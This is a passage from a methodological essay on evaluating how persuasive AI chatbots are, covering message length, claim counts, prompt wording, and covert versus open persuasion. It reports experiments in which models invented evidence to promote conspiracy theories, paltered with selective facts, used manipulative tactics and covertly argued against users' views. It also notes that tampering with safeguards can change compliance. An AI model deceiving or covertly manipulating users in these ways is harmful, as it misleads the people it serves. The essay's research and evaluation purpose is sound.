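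Both terms on the right contain $Y(\text{short, fast})$, the effect of an AI that writes 51 words and sends them at once, which the experiment did not test. If that effect had been 4 points lower than the original AI's, length would account for nearly all of the 4.2-point drop. If it had been 1 point lower, the waiting would account for the other 3.2. The waiting might even have increased the effect, in which case cutting the words alone would have reduced it by more than 4.2 points.

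With the delay, a participant spent nearly ten minutes waiting for replies over 6.4 turns. In that time, they could have thought of objections or lost interest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate the AI's claims and argue against them. They add that opinions formed with so little scrutiny should fade faster, but in their follow-up months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the human persuaders had. This is some evidence against the idea that speed works by preventing thought, though speed could still matter in other ways.

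The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. Length and speed are both parts of throughput, so restricting them together is reasonable for testing a claim about throughput as a whole. But a developer choosing between a word limit and a delay as a safeguard would also need the missing condition, and ideally a fourth in which the AI writes long messages slowly.

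The restrictions lowered ratings of how strong the conversation partner's arguments were and how much the participants had learned, each by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much (6.8 and 6.4 points), while participants rated the AI 7.5 points more human. The researchers conclude that the restrictions mainly removed information.

This is a sensible reading, but such ratings tend to move together. In a later experiment on charitable giving, the team instructed the AI to use only one approach, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above professional fundraisers on all seven approaches in the questionnaire, including emotional appeals and pressure to commit. Either the AI also used approaches it wasn't asked to use, or people who found it convincing rated it highly on everything. If the second explanation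 is right, a fall in the rating for "strong arguments" may be partly a result of weaker persuasion rather than its cause.

The experiment also measured the 4.2-point loss only in models told to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. Presenting facts takes space, so a model that asked questions or told a short personal story might lose much less when limited to 51 words instead of 294. Because the experiment compared only two lengths, it doesn't show whether the AI's advantage grows steadily between them or appears mostly in the first hundred words.

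*Reasoning or Rambling?* varied the maximum number of tokens a language model could write when trying to persuade another language model. This changes length more directly, although a hard limit can cut an argument off before it reaches its point. AI judges have their own length preferences, as the benchmark results on concise and detailed answers showed, so the study doesn't establish how people would respond.

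### Words or claims?

Longer replies usually contain more claims, and both Hackenburg studies suggest that the claims, more than the length itself, make replies persuasive. In the debater study, the average number of fact-checkable claims in a condition, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. When the researchers analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was the better predictor.

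The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, even though it was measured less accurately. A computer can count words exactly, but deciding what is a separate checkable claim takes judgement. In the *Levers* study, the counts made by GPT-4o and by professional fact-checkers had a correlation of 0.87, which is good but not perfect. Random counting errors normally make a predictor look weaker, so the result for claims is more impressive than it may look.

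Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the *Levers* study that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The estimate comes from comparing the strategies that they randomly assigned to the models. Strategies that made a model produce more claims also tended to make it more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that claim counts explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% among models from the leading developers. These percentages are the share of the variation that can be predicted from claim counts, whatever the cause.

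Comparing strategies avoids the problem of talkative or stubborn participants, since chance decided who got which strategy. It has a different weakness. Dividing the change in persuasion by the change in claims gives the effect of a claim only if the strategy influenced people through claims and in no other way:

$$\text{points per claim} = \frac{\text{change in persuasive effect}}{\text{change in number of claims}}$$

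Telling the model to concentrate on facts presumably also changes how long its replies are, how confident they sound and how much they discuss the participant's feelings. The formula counts any effect of these changes as an effect of the claims.

One way to check the assumption is to apply the same formula to other changes that altered the number of claims. If all the changes affected persuasion only through the number of claims, and each claim had about the same effect, the results should roughly agree. Besides the restrictions on the AI, the two studies include coaching for the debaters and reward modelling, in which the persuading model drafts at least twelve replies at each turn and a second model picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive.

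| Change | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the AI's length and speed | −25 | −4.2 | 0.17 |
| Coaching the debaters | +1.6 | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward modelling, open models | +1.15 | +2.32 | 2.0 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models (third *Levers* experiment) | +0.32 | +0.80 | 2.5 |

The answers differ more than tenfold. Some of this is noise, because neither the effect of coaching nor the increase of 0.32 claims was clearly different from zero. Diminishing returns could also explain some of it, because a fourth claim probably adds more than a thirty-fourth. But at 0.30 points each, the extra 1.15 claims from reward modelling would add only 0.35 points, about 15% of the gain among open models. The second model must have been selecting for something besides the number of claims, perhaps length, tone, relevance to what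 the participant had just said, or better claims.

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the number of claims alone explains persuasion. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters.

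Allowing for diminishing returns doesn't remove the puzzle. Suppose persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and that the AI's fall from 37 claims to 12 produced the entire loss of 4.2 points. The restricted AI should then have beaten the coached debaters by:

$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

The actual difference was 0.0, and the upper end of the interval was only 1.6. The same calculation with the approximate word totals (1,900 for the unrestricted AI, 330 for the restricted AI and 290 for the debaters) predicts a lead of about 0.3 points, which fits much better.

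This doesn't show that persuasion depends on words rather than claims. The debaters and the restricted AI also replied at similar speeds, and the debaters may have had human advantages, such as a better sense of which objection to answer, that made up for having fewer facts. The two versions of the debater study's regression fit this possibility. At the same number of claims, people were slightly less persuasive than the AI when Hackenburg and colleagues left out the restricted AI, and slightly more persuasive when they included it. Neither gap was statistically clear, but we would expect this shift if the restricted AI was less persuasive than its number of claims would predict. Claims probably account for a large part of the AI's advantage, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for all of it.

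The restricted AI used about five-sixths fewer words but made only about two-thirds fewer claims, going from about one claim every 50 words to one every 27. A word limit will therefore often produce denser text, so an evaluator can't assume that halving the length halves the information.

In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026), Schoenegger and colleagues had either a language model or a paid human try to steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz. Word count appeared to mediate the model's persuasive advantage when they analysed it as the only mediator, but not when they included other features of the text.

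A mediation analysis that tests only word count also attributes to it the effects of any correlated features. Longer messages may, for example, contain more facts, use more formal language and sound more certain. When the analysis includes these features too, which one appears most important may depend partly on how well the researchers measured each. If word count's apparent effect shrinks in such an analysis, that is a good reason to distrust any study that reports word count as the mechanism after testing nothing else, but it is weaker evidence that length has no influence of its own.

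Another question, which goes back to 1984, is whether people weigh the claims or merely notice how many there are. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and participants who heard more false claims felt they had learned just as much.

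The Hackenburg studies can't tell us whether participants examined the model's claims or simply responded to how many there were, because the studies didn't vary how much the claims would prove if true. A false claim can be a strong argument to someone who believes it. If a chatbot says that a sugar tax halved childhood obesity in some country, a careful listener who can't check the figure has good reason to be impressed. Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments were different, since a reader could see that they were weak without looking anything up.

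A cleaner experiment would have the same model argue for the same policy in three ways: five claims in 100 words, the same five claims in 300 words, and fifteen claims in 300 words. Comparing the first two would show the effect of padding, as in the 1985 experiment. Comparing the last two would show the effect of adding claims at a fixed length, which includes the effect of cutting explanation to make room for them.

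The result may also depend on which outcome is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes. The number of claims in a conversation may therefore not predict whether people sign a petition about a policy, even if it predicts what they say about that policy.

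### A single message against a conversation

Comparisons between a single message and a conversation have a similar problem. In the *Levers* study, conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, a larger model from the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues report these differences as increases of 41% and 52%, so the messages must have had an effect of about 7 points and the conversations a little over 10.

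The difference could come from length as well as interaction. In a conversation, the model can answer a person's specific objection, and the person has to put their own view into words. But the conversations in the study also lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. Even if each of the model's replies had been only 100 words long, participants would have read 700 words, more than three times as many as in the message. The extra text probably also gave them more facts.

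By the study's own estimate of 0.30 points per claim, about ten additional claims would produce the gap of 2.94 points without any contribution from interaction. A difference that large is plausible, since one version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information and fewer than 10 with the other strategies. The 0.30 figure may be wrong for this purpose, for the reasons already given, but the calculation still shows that the gap doesn't establish a benefit of interaction.

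A government agency that wants to know whether chatbots are a bigger threat than automated 200-word leaflets still needs only the total effect. But the 3-point gap is misleading as evidence that dialogue is persuasive in itself, or that a company could make a chatbot safer by having it give one long answer instead of several short ones.

Two further conditions would help separate the effect of interaction from that of length. In the first, each participant would read, as a single text, everything the model had written to another participant. The words and claims would be the same in both formats, and only the exchange would be missing. However, replies to a stranger's objections can read oddly, and tidying them up would change the text. In the second, the model would hold a conversation but be limited to 200 words in total. The first condition would measure what interaction adds to a lot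 of text and the second what it adds to a little, and the results could well differ.

The restricted AI in the debater study came fairly close to the second condition, writing about 330 words over about six turns. Its effect was a little under 10 points, compared with about 7 for the 200-word messages in the *Levers* study. This might mean conversation helps even when the model writes little. But the debater study used newer models, different issues and a different control group, any of which could produce a gap of that size.

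*Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which all of the AI treatments changed people's attitudes, but interacting with the AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. This seems to contradict the *Levers* result, but both could be right. Interaction may help only when the conversation is long enough to bring in new material, or it may help some models more than others. It may also matter less when the single message is a good one, much as the one-sided flip cards in Google DeepMind's experiments left the model with less of an advantage on health questions.

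The *Levers* study is large enough that its gap is unlikely to be a fluke, so the two studies probably disagree because of what each team compared. Before concluding that the dispute is over whether dialogue persuades, one would want to know how many words and claims participants saw in each condition of both studies. If the conversations contained much more text than the messages in the *Levers* study but not in the other, the amount of text could explain why only one team found an advantage.

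## How the wording of instructions changes the measured effect

Researchers usually write an instruction and let the model write the replies, so the instruction affects the replies' length, accuracy and tone. Changing the instruction can alter the measured effect about as much as changing the model, and an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less persuasive.

### Paraphrases and strategies

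"Be as persuasive as you can" and "argue as convincingly as possible" are paraphrase variants. An evaluator who planned to use one would normally accept the other. "Persuade the user with facts and evidence" is a strategy variant, because it tells the model how to persuade.

Suppose a model has a persuasive effect of 9 points with one wording and 7 with another. If the wordings are paraphrases, the 2-point gap shows how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice, so it belongs in the uncertainty around the estimate. An evaluator who used only the first wording and reports 9 points, give or take 1, overstates the precision of the result, because that margin covers only the chance selection of participants. If the wordings tell the model to use different strategies, the gap is a finding about how to persuade people, and averaging the two results would hide it.

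Argyle and colleagues similarly distinguish theoretically meaningful variation in messages from incidental features of a message or its sender. They suggest that language models can help, because a model can produce many versions of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format. But if a single instruction produced all the versions, the text varies while the instruction's own incidental features stay the same.

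It isn't always obvious whether a new wording is a paraphrase or a change of strategy. "Persuade the user by any means that work" looks like a paraphrase of the basic instruction, but a model might treat it as permission to lie. Comparing the replies is a partial check. If two wordings lead to replies of similar length, with similar numbers of claims and similar accuracy, it is reasonable to treat them as paraphrases. When a study compares strategies, part of the gap may also come from the particular words the researchers chose for each one. A study with only one wording per strategy can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the wording.

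### Eight strategies in one experiment

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including the basic prompt and the information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence. Others named a strategy such as storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds) or deep canvassing (a doorstep campaigning technique in which the persuader listens without judging and asks about the person's own experiences).

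The information prompt did best, beating the basic prompt by about 2.3 points, compared with 1.37 points for the next-best strategy. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

These gaps are large compared with the differences between models. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.51 points and xAI's Grok-3 had an effect of 9.05. An evaluator who gave Grok-3 the information prompt and GPT-4.5 the basic one could easily have ranked Grok-3 higher.

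The poor results for deep canvassing don't show that the technique is weak. The basic prompt lets the model argue as it likes, so a more specific instruction can make it less persuasive by replacing something it would otherwise have done. For example, a model that spends its turns asking questions has less room for evidence. Listening may also be more persuasive from a human canvasser than from a chatbot in a nine-minute text conversation with a paid survey participant.

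The information prompt also changes more than style. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it added more than 15 fact-checkable claims to the average conversation. Even if those claims were packed as densely as the restricted AI's were in the debater study, 15 of them would take roughly 400 words. The prompt therefore probably changed how much people read as well as what kind of argument they read. Accuracy changed too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

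A model's knowledge and training limit how well it can follow the information prompt. If each extra claim really added the 0.30 points the study estimated, 15 more claims would add 4.5 points, about twice the prompt's average benefit across models. Comparing models using only this prompt would then favour this version of GPT-4o over a model that produced few extra claims in response.

### When the best prompt depends on the model

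*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives a clear example of how the wording of instructions can change the measured effect. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots argued about a $15 federal minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each chatbot received either an information prompt or a plain prompt that gave no advice on how to persuade. In the first experiment, the information prompt was copied word for word from the *Levers* study.

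The second experiment, in November 2025, tested three newer models and retested Grok 4. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a placebo group.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
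| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. Chen and colleagues describe the ranking of models as stable, with Claude at the top and Grok at the bottom. That ranking is fairly stable across the two issues, but it combines results from both prompts, and neither prompt alone produces it.

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction between model and prompt. For two models, it is the difference between what the information prompt does to one and what it does to the other. With $Y$ as the persuasive effect:

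$$\left[Y(\text{GPT-5, info}) - Y(\text{GPT-5, plain})\right] - \left[Y(\text{Claude, info}) - Y(\text{Claude, plain})\right]$$

$$= (11.0 - 20.4) - (20.3 - 17.4) = -12.3 \text{ points}$$

If the interaction were zero, the gap between the two models would be the same with either prompt, so one prompt would be enough to compare them.

The estimates are rough because each combination of model and prompt is based on only about 600 conversations, with standard errors from 2.3 to 5.4 points. The gains of about 3 points for Claude and Grok could easily be chance. In the first experiment, which tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 on a larger sample, the information prompt improved both by less than a point. The drop for GPT-5 is more believable, partly because the first experiment also found a drop for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which fell 4.4 points, from 17.1 to 12.7, with a standard error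 of about 1.6. There is decent evidence that the information prompt reduced the measured effect for two OpenAI models, but only weak evidence that it increased the effect for other companies' models.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain prompt was exceptionally likely to urge people to take concrete action, such as calling a state representative. Each additional point for such calls to action, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.38 points more attitude change, also on a five-point scale. Scores for citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change.

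Perhaps the information prompt made GPT-5 replace calls to action with statistics. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree, so agreement may have produced some of the calls to action. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning. An experiment that randomly told GPT-5 to include or omit calls to action would answer the question better than ratings can.

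Averaged over models, the information prompt had no advantage in either experiment, which conflicts with the *Levers* result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they tested different models. Their second explanation concerns a study led by Lin. PsyPost reports that chatbots in that study lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model's replies worse in general, which would exaggerate the importance of facts. That is a fair criticism of a ban, but it can't explain the disagreement with *Levers*, because the prompts in both *Levers* and Chen's study asked for more facts.

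Differences between the models are a more likely explanation, since an instruction to provide evidence makes little difference when a model already provides plenty. The issues may matter too. The *Levers* study covered 707 political issues, many of which participants had probably never thought about, while Americans have heard a great deal about the minimum wage.

### Three ways to summarise a model

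When the effect of a prompt's wording differs between models, an evaluator has to decide which number represents each model. The figures below are made-up persuasive effects, in points, for two models, C and D.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

C leads by 3 points with the basic prompt, and D leads by 2 with the information prompt. C's average is half a point higher, but D's maximum is 2 points higher.

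Testing models with a single fixed prompt shows only how they respond to that prompt. This is enough for a company that will deploy a chatbot with one unchanging instruction and wants to choose a model for it. It is much less suitable for a general ranking, especially if the evaluator refined the prompt while trying it out on one of the models.

The average answers a question about typical use, but only if the tested prompts occur about as often in practice as they do in the experiment. If $w$ is the share of users who write something like the information prompt, the averages are:

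$$C: 9(1-w) + 10w = 9 + w \qquad D: 6(1-w) + 12w = 6 + 6w$$

C and D are equally persuasive on average when $w$, the share of users who ask for information, is 0.6. C is more persuasive below that share, and D is more persuasive above it. Evaluators rarely know the share, so when they weight prompts equally, it is usually for convenience.

Using many prompts makes the average measured effect less dependent on any one of them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, drew the instruction for some conversations at random from a pool of 200 generated prompts. A different way of generating the prompts might still give a different average.

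The result from each model's best prompt is the natural measure for misuse because it shows what a determined user could achieve. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by about 3 points when results from the prompts are combined, but their best results are nearly identical (20.3 and 20.4). Someone worried about a propaganda campaign would therefore treat the two models as equally persuasive.

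The best result among the tested prompts is only a lower limit on the effect a model can have, because a user may find a better prompt that nobody tested. Chance can also inflate the best result. Suppose eight prompts are equally effective and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 1.4 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the best prompt with half of the participants and measuring its effect on the other half. They also need to search equally hard for effective prompts for every model, since testing twenty prompts on one model and three on another tends to give the first a higher best result.

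### The best prompt also depends on the outcome

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Their second experiment compared eight strategies with 9,950 British adults. The information prompt was among the most effective at raising support for the petition but the least effective at getting people to sign, although it still increased signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign came second, at 21.2 points.

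The first experiment had similar results. The information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the prompts from the pool of 200, which the researchers treated as the alternative. Signing rose by about the same amount with both, 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others.

One reason may be that the two outcomes depend on different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. Someone who already wants more trees protected doesn't need another statistic about woodland and may only need encouragement to sign.

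Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. But their correlation of 0.18 is based on only eight strategies, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to +0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The narrower result for the information prompt is better supported, because its advantage on attitudes did not extend to signing in either experiment. An evaluator who uses attitude ratings to choose the strongest prompt may therefore underestimate how well the model can get people to act.

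### Accuracy and refusals

An instruction can also change whether the model tells the truth and whether it cooperates. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which both happened. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory.

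The researchers had no control group because beliefs had barely changed after unrelated conversations in earlier work. Their figures therefore show changes from the first rating, and these measure persuasion only if beliefs would also have barely changed after unrelated conversations in this study.

With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. In the next experiment, the researchers added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. Arguing against the theory remained almost as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it became much less effective.

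| When GPT-4o argued for the theory | Original instruction | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (points) | +11.9 | +4.55 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Conversations in which the model tried to promote the theory | 97% | 85.2% |

The number of relevant factual claims hardly changed. Across both directions of argument, it averaged 12.6 per conversation in the first experiment and 12.0 in the second. An evaluator who recorded only the number of claims could have missed the instruction's effect.

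Part of the drop in belief came from refusals. In the 14.8% of conversations where the model didn't promote the theory, it often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The average change $c$ in the remaining conversations must then have been about 7.8 points:

$$0.852\,c + 0.148 \times (-14.4) = 4.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 7.8$$

If every conversation had produced a rise of 7.8 points, the accuracy instruction would have reduced the effect by about 4.1 points instead of 7.35. By this estimate, refusals account for a little under half of the reduction and weaker persuasion for the rest. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals, which seems too strong.

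The calculation is only approximate, because the model agreed or refused after the random assignment. GPT-4o may have been more willing to promote theories with some factual support, and people may be easier to persuade of those theories. For a fairer comparison, Costello and colleagues looked at conversations in which the model debunked theories it would also have agreed to promote. Promoting was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking, so refusals don't fully explain the difference.

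Participants were also not randomly assigned to the accuracy instruction, because the researchers recruited for the two experiments separately. A difference between the samples could in principle explain the drop. It would be a strange difference, though, because it would have to make people less easily persuaded by a model promoting conspiracy theories without making them noticeably harder to talk out of believing one.

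Even with the accuracy instruction, the model raised belief by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. A low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't misleading people.

The effect of an instruction that permits lying depends heavily on the model. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence. When asked to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points because it followed the instruction in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against the theories.

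GPT-5.2 was persuasive, but it changed people's beliefs by 14 points in the opposite direction from the one requested. A persuasion score for a harmful task depends on both how often a model complies and how well it persuades. Different wording, or tampering with the model's safeguards, could change how often it complies without changing how well it persuades, so the share of conversations in which the model followed its instructions needs to appear next to the effect. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is just as sensitive to wording. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, Gemini used such tactics in 30.3% of its responses when Google DeepMind's researchers explicitly told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal.

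### Instructions that change how much persuasion people meet

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Outside a survey, the instruction may determine whether such a conversation happens. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

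Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the differences were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The open conversation's effect was close to the best results in the comparison of frontier models, so it worked about as well as one would expect from survey experiments.

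The tenfold gap doesn't show that covert arguments are a tenth as persuasive as open ones. The covert chatbot waited for people to mention the policy, and many people go eight weeks without discussing economic policy with a chatbot. The average effect on everyone in the group depends on both the number of people who met the arguments and how the arguments affected them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people exposed} \times \text{average effect among those exposed}$$

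If the covert arguments were as effective as the open conversation for the people who saw them, about 9% of people seeing them would be enough to produce the result (0.034 / 0.36 = 0.094). If everyone saw them, they had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. The averages fit both possibilities. Distinguishing them would require knowing how many people raised the policy, how often they did so, and how much the chatbot then wrote about it.

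Differences in timing could also explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Some of the covert arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, and persuasion fades. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. But if 40% of the open conversation's effect had remained, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert result.

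Openness itself is a less likely explanation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with British participants, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. If that holds here, openness would have made the single conversation less effective, and low exposure or weak arguments would explain even more of why the covert effect was small.

A useful intermediate condition would ensure that participants discuss the subject with the model, without asking the model to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes close to this. People talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far, and the researchers deliberately left persuasive instructions out of the prompt so that the model would only maintain a stance. Because everyone still discusses the subject in a design like this, low exposure can't explain a small effect.

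Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a chatbot that waits to be asked. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues likewise suspect that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI is getting people to engage with it, more than finding the right rhetorical technique. But a chatbot's owner could increase exposure by telling it to bring up the policy unprompted, though users might notice and leave.

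Suppose one instruction produces a 10-point effect when users discuss a policy with the chatbot, but only 5% of users do. Another tells the chatbot to raise the policy unprompted, which irritates people and reduces the effect to 4 points, but 60% of users discuss it. In a survey experiment where every participant had to discuss the policy, the first instruction would appear much more persuasive. Yet its average effect across all users is only 0.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the second.

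## Why one message or prompt cannot stand for a whole condition

When a single text represents each condition, its peculiarities can be mistaken for an effect of the condition. The usual remedy is stimulus sampling, which means testing several examples of each category of stimulus (psychologists' term for anything they show to participants). Jackson and Jacobs made an early case for it in persuasion research in *Generalizing about Messages* (1983). According to Brashers and Jackson's *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (1999), Jackson and Jacobs wanted researchers to include several messages in each treatment and to treat the differences between messages as a source of random variation in the results.

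An alternative to using multiple messages in each study was to keep testing one message per condition and let later meta-analyses average over many such studies. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) compares the two strategies and favours multiple messages as more dependable, efficient and practical. The case for multiple messages is even stronger with language models, because a model can write 20 messages in a few minutes, and a developer has to decide whether to release it long before other teams could publish 20 studies of it.

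### One child and one adult

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, use research on child witnesses to illustrate the problem. Several teams had filmed a child and an adult giving the same scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible the witness was. Some teams found that jurors trusted children less than adults, some found the opposite, and some found no difference. The researchers attributed any difference to age because the script was the same, but they had used only one or two witnesses of each age.

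Wells and two other colleagues then tested 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, and seven jurors rated the credibility of each one. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier results could easily have depended on which child each team filmed.

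Wells and Windschitl's reasoning implies that an experiment with one emotional and one factual message has an effective sample size of one message per condition, however many people take part.

The result can even be the opposite of the true difference, which is called diametrical error. Suppose adults are more credible than children on average, but the two groups overlap by about half. If a researcher picks one of 14 children and one of 14 adults at random, there is a 10.7% chance that the child will be more credible. Recruiting more jurors only makes the misleading difference more likely to be statistically significant.

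Two messages of each kind are better than one, but still too few. If the two kinds are equally persuasive on average and a researcher draws two of each, both messages of one kind will beat both of the other a third of the time.

Even experts overlook the problem. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychologists and students a fictional study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got directions 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the study's author concluded that the asker's gender mattered. Fewer than 15% of the psychology professors objected that the study had used only one man and one woman. When the description named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Reports on language models could likewise name the specific messages they compared, because readers are less likely to generalise about factual appeals from a sentence such as "message 14 was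 more persuasive than message 3".

A study can use a single text without this confound if the text appears in every condition. For example, a researcher might show everyone the same article and tell half of them that an AI wrote it. The article's peculiarities can't explain a difference between the groups because both read it, although the label might matter less with a different article.

### How much texts vary

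One message cannot stand for a whole condition because texts of the same kind can differ in how persuasive they are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices such as whether to use a story or whether to use humour. For each choice, they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall. In 28 of the 30 cases, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the form that was more persuasive on average could easily be less persuasive in the next study.

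Stories, for example, were slightly more persuasive than other formats, with an average correlation of 0.067. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an advantage of about 2.7 points. The prediction interval runs from −0.107 to 0.237, so the next study might find stories anywhere from 4 points worse to 10 points better. Specifying the audience or the type of message hardly helped predict whether an effect would be positive or negative. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at results under one such condition at a time, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both possibilities.

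The amount of evidence was one of the two exceptions. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive on average, and the prediction interval was entirely positive (0.040 to 0.395). This fits the finding that language models persuade better when they make more claims, though more evidence normally also means more words.

These intervals probably exaggerate how much effects vary because of the text alone, since the studies also differed in topic, audience and outcome. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, looked at experiments that each tested many messages, mostly about vaccination. Their best guess is that the standard deviation of the messages' true effects is about 40% of the average effect, though they call the evidence severely limited and also consider 20% and 60%. If the average effect is 5 points, 40% gives a standard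 deviation of 2 points.

### What a single text does to the margin of error

Suppose an evaluator compares two conditions, each with $k$ texts and $n$ people, and each person reads one text. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true effects of texts within a condition and $e$ the standard deviation of ratings among people who read the same text. The squared standard error of the difference between the conditions is:

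$$SE^2 = 2\left(\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{e^2}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the luck of which texts the evaluator happened to use, and averaging over more texts reduces it. The second is the luck of which people took part. Both conditions contribute equally, which explains the factor of 2. With $s = 2$, $e = 20$, $n = 1{,}000$ and three texts per condition:

$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{4}{3} + \frac{400}{1{,}000}\right)} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

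An evaluator who ignores the variation between texts leaves out the first term and reports a standard error of 0.9 points, however many texts there were. The last column of the table shows how often this evaluator would find a statistically significant difference when the two kinds of text are equally persuasive on average, which should happen 5% of the time.

| Texts per condition | Correct standard error (points) | False positives if the evaluator ignores text variation |
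|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 35% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 11% |

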